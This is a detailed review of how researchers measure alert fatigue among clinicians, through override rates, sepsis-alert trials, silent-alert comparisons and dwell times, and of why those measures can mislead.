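The first clinician also overrode two true alerts. Each patient had a 2.5 percent risk when the clinician decided, well below the threshold, although someone who looked only at outcomes would count both overrides as errors. Whether the overrides were sound depends on how the threshold weighs the benefit of acting on a true alert against the harm of acting on a false one. If the benefit were more than 39 times the harm, the threshold would fall below 2.5 percent and the clinician should have acted on every alert. A ratio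 of 39 is quite plausible when the action is as simple as a second look at the patient.

### What judgement and fatigue each predict

If the override rate cannot distinguish the two clinicians, the way overrides vary might. Sound judgement and fatigue lead to different expectations:

| Comparison | Sound judgement | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| True and false alerts | More overrides of false alerts, except where treatment has begun | Similar override rates for both |
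| Types of alert | Rates differ with the accuracy and the stakes of each type | Similar rates for every type |
| Time of day | Similar rates for similar patients | More overrides late in a shift, including for high-risk patients |
| Repeat alerts | The same answer until the patient's condition changes | More overrides with each repeat, even if the patient gets worse |

The second row is the test for general fatigue that Ray and colleagues suggested. They add that if override rates were similar across alert types, the most relevant type would have the most inappropriate overrides. For example, if a tired clinician overrode 80 percent of alerts of every type, they would override 40 true alerts out of 100 alerts with a PPV of 50 percent, but only 4 out of 100 with a PPV of 5 percent.

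This test works for general fatigue that affects every alert. A clinician can also become desensitised to only one type of alert, and override rates would then differ between types even though the clinician was responding out of habit. Similar rates could also reflect good judgement if the types were equally accurate and important. The test is easier to apply to medication alerts, which come in many types, than to predictive alerts, because a ward may have only one or two types of predictive alert.

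Some evidence suggests that overrides of medication alerts depend on more than the merits of each alert. *Alert Fatigue by Other Names* (Kordek, 2013) describes a comparison by Paterno and colleagues of two hospitals with the same record system and drug interaction database. One hospital sorted its alerts by severity and stopped the least serious ones from interrupting doctors. Doctors there accepted 29 percent of the moderately severe alerts, compared with 10 percent at the other hospital. Differences in staff and patients may explain part of the gap, but the rates should have been closer if doctors had judged every interaction on its merits.

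Time of day is harder to interpret, because the alerts may change over the day. Morning blood tests give the model new data on many patients at once, and night staff often cover patients they have not met. Workload also changes the threshold. When a clinician is busy, a false alert takes time away from another patient, so *h* is larger. If *h* doubles and *b* stays the same, the threshold rises from 10 to 18 percent. A clinician with perfect judgement would then start to override alerts with a 15 percent risk, so the override rate would go up at busy times without any fatigue. These extra overrides would involve patients whose risk is just above the old threshold, whereas fatigue would also add overrides for patients at high risk.

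A clinician who has just examined a patient and ruled out sepsis should override a repeat alert if nothing has changed, so good judgement would produce a high override rate on repeat alerts. The repeats that are informative about alert fatigue are those that follow a new fever or a fall in blood pressure. To identify these, researchers need to know what changed between alerts, which a count of repeats does not show.

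### How people respond to unreliable warnings

A low PPV is a good reason to override alerts, but it can also cause fatigue that makes people override them carelessly. A higher override rate where the PPV is low could therefore reflect sound judgement or fatigue. Laboratory experiments can help distinguish the two because researchers control the PPV, the rewards and the workload.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, a pattern known as probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

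Probability matching is a poor strategy if people have no way to tell which alarms are true, although it can look like good judgement because the response rate follows the PPV. If 30 of 100 alarms are true, someone who answers 30 at random will judge 58 alarms correctly on average (9 true ones answered and 49 false ones ignored), while someone who ignores them all will judge 70 correctly. The safety problem is worse at low PPVs. If 10 of 100 alarms are true, someone who answers 10 at random will catch one of the 10 true alarms on average. Kordek asks whether alert fatigue is a form of probability matching or a decision to ignore every alert for efficiency.

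Matching also seems to be more an intuition than a considered policy. In *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, Koehler and James (2009) found that people matched in experiments with money at stake, even when there was no pattern to exploit. Many of them rated the better strategy as superior once someone described it. So if a hospital's alerts have a PPV of 12 percent and clinicians accept 12 percent of them, the hospital can't be sure that they are accepting the right ones.

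Clinicians can usually check an alert by examining the patient, and being able to check makes a large difference. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. Participants did mental arithmetic while an alarm system flagged containers that might be faulty. The alarms had a PPV of 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The system was equally sensitive for every group, and only the frequency of faults differed.

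In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. At the lower PPVs, the average response rate looked like probability matching, but few individuals followed that pattern. Of the 35 people whose alarms had a PPV of 50 percent or less, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and 3 answered nearly all. A hospital ward's average response rate could hide a similar mixture.

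In the second experiment, participants could check each alarm against accurate data, but each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do arithmetic. With this option, almost nobody ignored all their alarms, and even the people whose alarms were 90 percent false checked most of them. As a result, participants at PPVs of 50 percent or less completed about 61 problems on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

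The groups whose alarms had a PPV of 10 percent are the closest match to clinicians who receive sepsis alerts. By the second half of the first experiment, participants in that group were leaving about 84 percent of alarms unanswered, with no way of knowing which were false. In the second experiment, the 10 percent group made the right decision on 98 percent of alarms, so it must have rejected around 90 percent of them, mostly after checking. In a hospital log, the second group would have had the higher override rate, even though it was more careful.

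In the third experiment, making the check take almost twice as long changed little. Adding another task in the fourth experiment had more effect. Participants whose alarms had a PPV of 10 percent ignored most of them, although they could have checked, and 3 of the 12 ignored more than 90 percent. At a PPV of 30 percent, checking was still the most common response. This suggests that a low PPV leads people to ignore alarms mainly when they cannot check them or are too busy, and hospital staff are often busy.

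Manzey and colleagues regard some of this ignoring as rational, "albeit not with respect to safety". Participants in their experiments gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, whether they had missed a fault or reworked a good container. This scoring makes *b* equal to *h*, which sets the threshold at 50 percent, so anyone who could not check an alarm with a PPV of 30 percent was better off ignoring it. At a hospital threshold of 10 percent, the same alarm would be worth answering. The participants were also students in a short session, so the experiments cannot show how years of alerts affect a nurse.

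### Learned distrust

Some clinicians override alerts because they have learned from experience that the system is usually wrong. Overriding for this reason is partly judgement, because it rests on evidence, but it also resembles fatigue, because the clinician may no longer look at the individual patient. If distrust is one of the causes of fatigue, as Ray and colleagues suggest, a clinician who has correctly learned that most alerts are false could still count as fatigued.

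Clinicians who correctly believe that most alerts are false may still be wrong to ignore them. In the example of the two clinicians, someone who knew only that 12 percent of the alerts were true should have answered all of them, because 12 percent is above the threshold. If the PPV were 4 percent, as Tuttle and colleagues found when they checked hour by hour, the same person should answer none, unless they could easily learn more. Clinicians usually can, by looking at the patient, so overriding every alert would be hard to defend even then.

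Distrust and exhaustion should respond differently to evidence. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) asked 80 students to sort faulty products from good ones with an automated aid. Half of the students had an aid that was better at the task than they were, but they did not rely on it enough. Telling students after each decision whether they had been right increased their trust in this better aid, their use of it and their performance. Students who trusted an aid more also relied on it more, but their confidence in their own ability did not affect how much they relied on it.

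If a hospital's clinicians override alerts because they distrust them, showing them how earlier alerts turned out should raise acceptance of an accurate model. More information would not help much if they have too many alerts to read. This test is imperfect because clinicians who have stopped looking at alerts may not notice that the model has improved. A rising override rate is also ambiguous, because clinicians may be tiring or may be learning that the alerts are poor.

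### Treating overrides as verdicts

Researchers sometimes assume that an override shows the alert was wrong. Hauskrecht and colleagues did so in a 2012 article, reposted as a preprint in May 2026, that compared their software with existing systems. Panels of three physicians reviewed each of 222 alerts from the software and found 25 to 66 percent of them useful, depending on how strongly the software had rated them. Hauskrecht and colleagues compared this with override rates of 49 to 96 percent from studies of medication alerts, which they assumed "closely approximate false alert rates", and concluded that their own results were favourable. They also acknowledged that fatigued clinicians may override useful alerts, which undermines the assumption.

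The override rate equals the share of false alerts only if clinicians override as many true alerts as they accept false ones. In the two-clinician example, the override rate of 80 percent is fairly close to the 88 percent of alerts that are false, but it is equally close for the clinician who reads the alerts and the one who does not. Using the override rate to estimate the share of false alerts is also circular in a study of fatigue, because if clinicians became tired and overrode more true alerts, the model would appear less accurate.

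The assumption has larger consequences when overrides become training data. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes training clinical AI on overrides, much as developers train chatbots on people's preferences between two answers. Each override would count as a clinician's preference for their own action over the system's recommendation. The paper treats overrides as a signal, rejecting the usual view that they are a symptom of alert fatigue and poor design.

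They do not treat all overrides alike. Their scheme has five types, according to why the clinician disagreed:

- The clinician knows something about the patient that the system does not.
- The clinician has the same information but judges it differently.
- The clinician agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools to act.
- A local protocol requires something else.
- The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation.

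None of the five describes a clinician who closes the alert without reading it. The third, whose overrides Singh and colleagues would exclude from training, comes closest, but it assumes that the clinician considered the recommendation and agreed with it. Singh and colleagues also describe a clinician who accepts 95 percent of recommendations without evaluating them, and they conclude that those acceptances carry almost no information. The same reasoning applies to a clinician who overrides 95 percent without evaluating them.

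Clinicians do not label their overrides by type, so the system would have to infer the type from the action they took instead, their past overrides, their colleagues' choices and any reasons they gave. It would also give more weight to clinicians with higher estimated capability, based partly on how well the trained model predicts their choices. If reflex overriding were common, a model trained mostly on overrides would tend to predict them, and a clinician who overrode every alert could wrongly be rated highly capable because their choices were easy to predict. Singh and colleagues recognise that the method is circular and propose to check the trained model against patients' outcomes.

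The method is designed for chronic illness, where the same clinicians respond to similar recommendations for months and the results become visible. Its designers describe sepsis scores as one-off events with little context or follow-up. Checking the outcome of a sepsis alert would also be difficult, because treatment can prevent the deterioration that would have shown the alert to be true. The designers have not yet reported tests of the method's predictions.

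Using overrides as training labels would mark 2 of the 12 true alerts as unwanted for the first clinician, and between 9 and 10 for the second. A model trained on the second clinician's overrides would stop alerting for many patients with sepsis. Singh and colleagues warn that such an error can be hard to correct, because clinicians cannot respond to a recommendation that the system no longer makes.

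## Acknowledgement without action: linking alerts to later orders

A nurse answers a sepsis alert with "will notify MD immediately", then helps another patient and forgets to call. A doctor closes the same kind of alert and a minute later orders antibiotics from the usual order screen. The alert log records the first response as an acceptance and the second as an override, although only the second patient was treated. Researchers can find both cases by searching patients' charts as well as the log.

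### Clicks and actions

The measure sorts alerts by what the clinician clicked and by whether anyone then took the recommended action. Each combination can come about in more than one way:

| | Someone acted | Nobody acted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The clinician followed the advice, or would have acted anyway | The clinician clicked to clear the window, forgot, or checked the patient and found nothing wrong |
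| Overridden | The clinician acted by another route, or a colleague did | The clinician saw no need to act, or never read the alert |

Non-responses need a row of their own, because a clinician who leaves an alert unanswered may still act on it.

The table removes patients who got the recommended care from the override count and shows how many acceptances had no visible result. It cannot identify fatigue by itself, because the bottom right cell can include both sound and habitual overrides.

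Herr, Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *Design Principles Developed through User-Centered and Socio-Technical Methods*, measured doctors' clicks on medication alerts (the "alert response") separately from the drugs they ultimately ordered (the "clinical response"). The alerts concerned pharmacogenomics, the effect of a patient's genes on how drugs work. If a doctor ordered clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots, for a patient whose body processes it poorly, the alert recommended prasugrel instead.

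In earlier data from real patients at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, clinicians accepted these alerts 42.5 percent of the time and ordered an alternative drug 22.5 percent of the time. If both figures cover the same alerts, clinicians accepted between 20 and 42.5 percent of them without ordering the alternative. The exact figure depends on how many of the orders followed an override, which the two totals do not show. An analyst has to match each click with its own order to fill in the table.

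Herr and colleagues compared clinicians' responses to alerts with their orders in a simulation. Twelve clinicians worked through 24 invented cases, half with the old alerts and half with a new design. Among cases that called for an order, the click and the order disagreed in 27 of 109 with the old alerts and in none of 110 with the new ones. Accepting a new alert changed the order automatically, whereas with the old alerts clinicians had to change it by hand.

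Fatigue is an unlikely explanation for the 27 mismatches. The clinicians had as much time as they needed and knew that a researcher was watching, and 10 of the 11 whose responses Herr and colleagues could analyse had at least one mismatch. The extra manual step in the old design is a better explanation. The new design hardly changed what clinicians clicked. They gave the expected answer to 69.5 percent of the old alerts and 72.7 percent of the new ones. The mismatches disappeared because clicking a response in the new design also placed the order.

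Designers can rarely do the same for a predictive alert, because the right response is often an examination or a phone call. This makes acceptances without action harder to prevent through design, so researchers have to look for them.

### What counts as acting

An analyst must first choose which actions to count. Giannini, Ginestra and colleagues (2019) studied a machine-learning sepsis alert at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals that prompted the care team to assess the patient at the bedside but did not require any treatment. A team that assessed the patient and found them well might place no orders, and an analyst looking only at orders would record that the team had not acted.

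Counting more kinds of order creates the opposite error. While the Pennsylvania alert was running silently, hidden from clinicians, 46.9 percent of the patients it flagged had a routine blood test within three hours. Counting those tests as responses would have credited clinicians with acting on almost half of the alerts.

Researchers can count even a single test in different ways. Hwang, Bond and Powell (2020), in *Sepsis Alerts in Emergency Departments*, found that some researchers counted any blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, while others counted only cultures taken before antibiotics. The stricter rule matches the guidelines, which put the culture first because antibiotics can stop the bacteria from growing in the laboratory. But a doctor who gave antibiotics at once and took the culture afterwards would fail the stricter rule.

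Analysts must also decide whose actions count as a response to an alert. In SCREEN, a trial on 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia, a rule-based sepsis alert notified the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team. The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, required both the bedside nurse and a physician to acknowledge each alert. A nurse who acknowledged it and called the doctor had responded appropriately, but the orders would be in the doctor's name. If the analyst counted only orders by the person who acknowledged the alert, the nurse would appear to have done nothing. If any colleague's order counted, a doctor who never looked at the alert would get credit for someone else's work. Counting any colleague's order suits a study of whether patients got care, but measuring fatigue in individual clinicians also requires a record of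 who took each action.

The hardest cases to classify are patients whose treatment began before the alert. *Do Customized Electronic Health Records Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected*, a study at the University of California San Francisco by Shimabukuro, Kangelaris and colleagues, compared 5,487 patients whose alert came before antibiotics with 1,597 (23 percent of the total) whose alert came after them. In a hypothetical set of 100 alerts with the same proportion, 23 patients would already be on antibiotics. If clinicians started antibiotics for 15 of the other 77, the action rate would be 38 percent counting earlier antibiotics as action, 15 percent counting them as inaction, and 19 percent leaving those 23 patients out.

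Studies commonly leave out patients who were already being treated. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting*, which replayed a model on past hospital stays, excluded alerts on patients already taking drugs against infection. Giannini and colleagues kept such patients but analysed them separately. They counted sepsis as "suspected" if the patient had active orders for at least two of three things in the 12 hours before the alert: broad-spectrum antibiotics, blood cultures and a lactate test, which can show that organs are short of oxygen. By this rule, clinicians already suspected sepsis in 27 percent of the patients flagged by the live alert. The true share may be higher, because clinicians can suspect sepsis before they order anything. In an earlier survey about a previous alert at the same hospitals, staff reported that they had strongly suspected sepsis in more than half of cases.

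Finally, the analyst needs to choose a time window and when it starts. The 22 studies in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, differed in whether they started timing at arrival, triage, the first vital signs or the alert itself. Only timing from the alert isolates what happened after it. Starting at the acknowledgement would be risky because busy clinicians may treat the patient first and acknowledge the alert later. In a small trial of 48 alerts, described in *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems*, clinicians acknowledged 60 percent of the alerts sent through the record system and 56 percent of those sent by pager before they had finished the recommended first treatments. They acknowledged the others afterwards, so a window that started at the acknowledgement would have missed treatment they had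 already given.

### Missing blood cultures in Sydney

The choice of window matters a great deal in an Australian study of what clinicians did after sepsis alerts. Li, Rathnayake and colleagues, in *Blood Culture Ordering After Sepsis Alerts and Subsequent Patient Outcomes*, examined records from a 570-bed teaching hospital in Sydney between December 2014 and June 2016. The hospital used a rule-based alert, which fired 8,222 times for the 4,092 patients in the study. Guidelines strongly recommend blood cultures when a clinician suspects sepsis, so Li and colleagues looked for the first culture ordered after each patient's first alert:

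| Time since the first alert | Patients with a culture ordered |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.3% |
| 3 hours | 4.2% |
| 6 hours | 5.7% |
| Any time later in the stay | 16.6% |

Clinicians ordered a culture for 679 patients. Among these patients, the median time from alert to order was 15.3 hours. Li and colleagues write in their discussion that fewer than 6 percent of the cultures were ordered within six hours, but their figure of 5.7 percent is a share of all the patients. Clinicians ordered 235 of the 679 cultures, or 35 percent, within six hours of the alert.

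A short window for linking orders to alerts makes clinicians look unresponsive, and a long one includes orders that the alert may not have prompted. A quarter of the cultures came more than 70 hours after the alert. By then a patient may well have developed a new fever, and a doctor who ordered a culture that late was probably responding to the fever.

Li and colleagues call the low rate and the delay concerning, and they suggest that the many alerts on patients without sepsis may have contributed to alert fatigue. The low rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because 3,156 (92 percent) of the 3,413 patients who had no culture after the alert were never diagnosed with sepsis. If clinicians had ordered a culture for every patient diagnosed with sepsis and nobody else, the rate would have been 11.7 percent, lower than the actual rate.

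The way Li and colleagues chose their patients also lowered the rate. They excluded anyone who had a culture before the alert, which is a reasonable way to handle care that had already begun. But this removed the patients whose infections clinicians had spotted before the alert, so the 4,092 who remained had given clinicians less reason for suspicion.

The 257 patients who were diagnosed with sepsis but had no culture after the alert are a better reason for concern. Sixty-five went to intensive care and 36 died. Some of their clinicians may have missed the infection or ignored the alert. Others may have given antibiotics without a culture, but Li and colleagues had no treatment data to check this. Their death rate was 14.0 percent, close to the 13.2 percent among sepsis patients who had a culture, but this does not show that the missing cultures were harmless, because doctors tend to order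 more tests for sicker patients.

The diagnoses are an imperfect reference standard too. Li and colleagues took them from hospital billing and discharge codes, and a positive culture makes a doctor more likely to record sepsis. Some of the 3,156 patients may have had sepsis that went undiagnosed because nobody tested for it. The main statistical result has the same problem. Patients with a culture had 5.89 times the odds of a sepsis diagnosis, which may be because clinicians chose well whom to test or because testing led to more recorded diagnoses.

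The study links alerts to later orders but leaves out whether the doctor accepted or overrode each alert, so it gives total orders without breaking them down by response. It counts a doctor who accepted the alert but forgot to order the culture the same as one who examined the patient and overrode the alert.

### Silent alerts as a comparison

Patients who trigger sepsis alerts are often visibly ill, and clinicians would test and treat many of them without any alert. Silent alerts can show how often this happens, as they did in the kidney disease trial by Samal and colleagues. Let *L* be the share of live alerts followed by an action and *S* the share of silent ones. If the two groups of patients are alike, *L* − *S* is the share of alerts that led to an additional action. If the alert also never discourages anyone from acting, *S*/*L* is the share of actions after live alerts that would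 have happened anyway.

Giannini and colleagues used this design. Their alert ran silently from January to mid-June 2016 and then went live until February 2017. The comparison covered two hospitals, with 22,280 patients in the silent period and 32,184 in the live one. The model flagged 1,540 and 2,137 of them. In the live period, nurses received the alert in the record system, and text messages went to the patient's other clinicians and a rapid response coordinator. Within three hours of the alert, the flagged patients had received the following care:

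| Action within 3 hours | Silent (*S*) | Live (*L*) | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine blood tests | 46.9% | 51.0% | +4.1 |
| Intravenous fluid bolus | 21.7% | 25.5% | +3.8 |
| Lactate test | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 |
| Blood cultures | 14.0% | 15.7% | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Any antibiotic | 17.3% | 16.9% | −0.4 (not significant) |

Clinicians gave fluids after one alert in four, but based on the silent period, about 85 percent of those patients would have received fluids anyway (21.7/25.5). It took about 26 alerts to produce one additional patient with a fluid bolus. Without the silent period, an analyst might have concluded that clinicians took the alerts fairly seriously.

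Clinicians in Philadelphia ordered cultures for 14 percent of patients within three hours of a silent alert, which they could not see, compared with 4.2 percent after a visible alert in Sydney. The difference is probably mainly due to the different alerts and the exclusion of earlier cultures in Sydney. Without silent alerts from the Sydney hospital for comparison, nobody can tell whether its visible alert increased the number of cultures.

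The same caution applies to overrides that clinicians seem to have acted on. If clinicians order cultures after 14 percent of silent alerts, they can be expected to order them after some overridden alerts even if the warnings had no effect. Overridden alerts probably concern patients who look less ill, so the expected rate for them would be somewhat lower than 14 percent. Only a rate clearly above this expected rate would suggest that clinicians took in the warning and acted on it outside the alert.

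A small difference between live and silent alerts does not mean that clinicians ignored the live ones. Giannini and colleagues suggest other reasons for the limited effect. Many patients looked stable when the alert fired, since it came a median of more than five hours before severe sepsis began, and it is unclear whether tests or antibiotics help at that stage. Clinicians often already knew about the danger. Some may have done the bedside assessment the alert was meant to prompt and decided to wait.

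Clinicians may have responded to the alerts in a way that a count of tests and antibiotics would have missed. About a quarter of flagged patients went to intensive care in both periods, but the median time from alert to transfer fell from 16 hours to 8. The change came mainly from patients whose clinicians had not already suspected sepsis. Giannini and colleagues compared many measures without adjusting for differences between the patients, so the result could be a coincidence. Deaths did not change significantly.

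Although the alert had no effect on antibiotics elsewhere, patients flagged by an alert in London hospitals were 35 percent more likely to receive intravenous antibiotics within an hour, according to ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert*.

### From no effect to fatigue

Some researchers infer fatigue when an alert fails to change care. In *Impact of an emergency department electronic sepsis surveillance system on patient mortality*, Austrian, Jamin and colleagues (2017) followed emergency patients with severe sepsis or septic shock before and after interruptive alerts began in February 2014. They used an interrupted time series, which checks whether a measure departs from its earlier trend when the intervention begins. The alerts used simple rules about vital signs and laboratory results. They caught 80.4 percent of cases, with a PPV of 14.6 percent.

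The time to the first lactate test, the use of blood cultures before antibiotics, and the death rate did not change. Stays became 16 percent shorter after the alerts began, but the result narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance (*P* = 0.007 against 0.006). It would also be hard to explain how the alert had shortened stays without affecting the care that Austrian and colleagues measured. They conclude that alert fatigue from the low PPV was probably the main reason for the disappointing results.

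Fatigue could explain these results, but so could clinicians acting without the alerts' help. All of these patients had severe sepsis, and emergency staff may have begun to test or treat most of them unaided, as clinicians did in the Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues. An alert that repeats what staff already know will not change the time to a lactate test, even if they read it in full. To choose between the explanations, researchers would have to set aside the patients whose care had already begun and see whether clinicians overlooked true alerts for the rest.

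### Random assignment

In the Pennsylvania comparison, the silent period ran from winter to early summer and the live period from summer to winter. Infections vary with the season, and American hospitals take on new junior doctors in July, so differences between the periods may not be due to the alerts alone. This weakness is common in studies with a silent period followed by a live one. A Mount Sinai study of 2,740 patients, *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives*, avoided it by sending deterioration alerts for one group while creating but not sending them for another. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

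SCREEN did use random assignment. All 45 wards began with the alert silent, and every two months the researchers switched it on in another five, in random order. The trial included about 60,000 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports that within 12 hours of an alert, clinicians were 1.30 times as likely to test lactate and 2.17 times as likely to order intravenous fluids when the alert was live as when it was silent. By the second ratio, about 46 percent of the patients who received fluids after a live alert would have received them anyway, compared with 85 percent in Pennsylvania. The risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15 percent lower with live alerts.

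This is much stronger evidence that clinicians responded, but they may not have been responding to the alert alone. The *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* counts training, feedback and audit as parts of the intervention, and each ward had training before its alert went live. Clinicians who expect an audit have another reason to act. The alert also fired for 14.6 percent of patients on wards where it was live and 17.6 percent where it was silent, so the two groups of patients with alerts may not have been fully comparable. More action was also not always better, since live alerts were associated with more infections by *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics.

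SEPTIC-ED, a trial run by Columbia University at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital, could help show whose response to an alert matters. It randomly assigned 25,668 emergency patients to four groups, in which an interruptive alert appeared to the nurse, the prescribing clinician, both or neither. The alert fired when a patient met the criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome, a set of fixed limits for temperature, pulse, breathing and white blood cells. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* lists time to sepsis treatment as the main outcome.

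SEPTIC-ED also handles earlier treatment differently for prescribers and nurses, in line with the work each does. It excludes patients from the prescriber alert if someone has already ordered sepsis treatment, and from the nurse alert if staff have already collected the samples or completed the treatment. According to BiotechHunter's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*, the trial finished collecting its main data in April 2024. Columbia does not seem to have published the results.

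Hospitals that can neither randomise an alert nor run it silently can use a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients whose scores fall just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this design to study a deterioration alert. If the threshold is 60, a patient who scores 61 is probably about as ill as one who scores 59, but only the first sets off an alert. A sudden jump at the threshold in the care patients receive is therefore likely to be the alert's effect. The method gives little information about patients with very high scores, for whom ignoring an alert is likely to be most dangerous.

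### Alerts that go straight to a response team

Some hospitals no longer rely on the bedside clinician to pass the alert on. RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. When a patient reaches the highest-risk threshold, the system notifies a rapid response team. Nahass and colleagues published an evaluation of the programme in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. Perry (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* that the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, and that mortality among them fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent.

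Bedside clinicians don't have to respond to the RWJBarnabas Health system's automatic notification, so it has no acceptance or override rate, but researchers can still count the events that follow it. According to *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* in Becker's Hospital Review, the share of high-risk stays with a rapid response activation rose from 25.3 percent before the system was introduced to 37.5 percent afterward, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. If the earlier rate would have continued without the system, about two-thirds of the later activations would have happened anyway.

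*Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes the system as activating the rapid response team automatically. If each notification had counted as an activation, nearly every patient who reached the threshold should have had one, but only 37.5 percent did. This suggests that someone was still deciding which patients needed the team. Those decisions could be sound or habitual, like a nurse's overrides, but a log of bedside clicks would not contain them.

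The programme also included staff education and alerts in the electronic record, and the researchers credit the lower mortality to the combination, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. Some of the additional activations may therefore have come from ward staff who called the team themselves after seeing an alert on screen or learning to recognise deterioration sooner.

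## Response time and time spent on the alert

Researchers use "response time" for two quantities. One is dwell time, the seconds between an alert appearing on screen and the clinician closing it. The other is the time from the alert firing to a clinical response, such as an assessment or an order, which can take minutes or hours. Fatigue should shorten dwell time and lengthen the time to a clinical response.

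### Seconds on the screen

McDaniel and colleagues introduced dwell time as a measure in *Alert dwell time* (2016), using times that a children's hospital had already logged. Dwell times for 25,965 drug-interaction alerts had a median of 8 seconds and ranged from 1 to 4,913 seconds (about 82 minutes). Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020) reported in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* that prescribers spent a median of 7 seconds on the more frequent alerts and 11 seconds on those that appeared only once.

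Other kinds of alert may get even less time. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias et al., 2019) timed 1.2 million interruptive alerts at Duke's hospitals and clinics over 17 months. Clinicians closed 67 percent of inpatient alerts and 39 percent of outpatient alerts in under 3 seconds. Most of these alerts were about missing data, documentation or a forgotten task. The study left out drug-interaction alerts because the system could not time them accurately.

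Alerts about patient safety stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, and other alerts for 2.6. Clinicians may have taken the safety alerts more seriously, but Elias and colleagues offer two other explanations. Safety alerts made up only 4.3 percent of firings, spread over 59 different messages, so each one was less familiar. They were also more likely to require typing or a change to an order. Inpatient alerts that needed one click took a little over 2 seconds, while those that needed a typed reply or a menu choice took about 7. Adding a menu to a one-click alert could therefore roughly triple its dwell time, even if clinicians gave the patient no more thought.

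The 5 percent of clinicians at Duke who received the most alerts averaged 169 a month and spent 788 seconds on them, or 4.7 seconds each. The average for all clinicians was 4.8 seconds. If the volume of alerts made clinicians click faster, this group should have had noticeably shorter dwell times. The similar averages are only weak evidence against overload, since a few very long times can pull an average up and this group may have seen a different mix of alerts.

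### Too fast to read

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) estimates from 190 studies that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that rate, a 40-word alert takes about 10 seconds to read, and 3 seconds is enough for about 12 words. By this standard, clinicians read few of the longer alerts at Duke in full.

Comparing response time with reading time is more precise when the text of the alert is known. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (2022) covers 66,049 alerts that reminded doctors at a hospital campus in Singapore to reconsider a urinary catheter that had been in place for a long time. The alert included an 18-word sentence about infections, which takes about 4.5 seconds to read. Doctors dismissed 72.5 percent of the alerts in under 3 seconds and 13 percent in under 1 second, so they usually can't have read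 even that sentence.

Many of the doctors had seen the alert before, though. It returned whenever a doctor opened the patient's record, until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason to keep it. Each patient set off an average of 35 alerts. Doctors who had already read the warning about infections didn't need to read it again, and a doctor who had just seen the patient might already know that the catheter had to stay.

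The average time doctors spent on the Singapore alert fell from 5.9 seconds at the first exposure to 2.4 seconds at the 60th. The paper treats quick dismissals as a sign of habit, but doctors would also get faster as they learned to recognise the window. The two averages also cover different sets of doctors, because only some received the alert 60 times. Those who did probably included many who kept dismissing it, since answering it would have stopped it for that patient.

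Dwell time fell similarly for a new alert at Duke that asked doctors to explain a patient's high blood pressure or say what they planned to do about it. The median was 10 seconds in the first two months and 6 seconds from the third month until the study ended. A drop that levels off so early looks more like doctors learning to use the form than fatigue building up with exposure, although a habit could also develop within three months.

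Elias and colleagues think that many of the alerts closed in under 2 seconds were probably closed out of habit, but they cannot rule out that clinicians recognised the message and made a decision in that time.

### Dwell time and correct decisions

Baysari and colleagues tested whether less time on an alert leads to worse decisions. They asked 127 university students to enter 60 prescriptions for invented patients, with alerts on 10, 50 or 80 percent of the orders depending on the group. All the students then entered the same 20 prescriptions, 10 of which set off an alert. They had to cancel the order if the alert flagged a real error and override the alert otherwise.

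| Orders with an alert in the first phase | Median dwell time in the second phase | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.6 seconds | 86.7% |
| 50% | 10.8 seconds | 91.1% |
| 80% | 10.2 seconds | 86.2% |

Students who had seen more alerts spent about a third less time on each one, but they were no less accurate. The time spent on an alert also did not predict whether the response was correct. The students may have become quicker at finding the relevant line. They had little clinical knowledge and used the system for a single session, so the experiment does not show that quick responses from doctors are harmless.

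A long dwell time isn't a reliable sign of careful thought either. The prescriber who took 82 minutes to close a drug alert at the children's hospital had probably walked away from the computer. Elias and colleagues excluded times over 10 minutes for this reason, but a 5-minute absence would still have looked like unusually careful reading. Confusing alerts also take longer to close. Baysari and colleagues cite experiments in which better-designed alerts led to faster responses.

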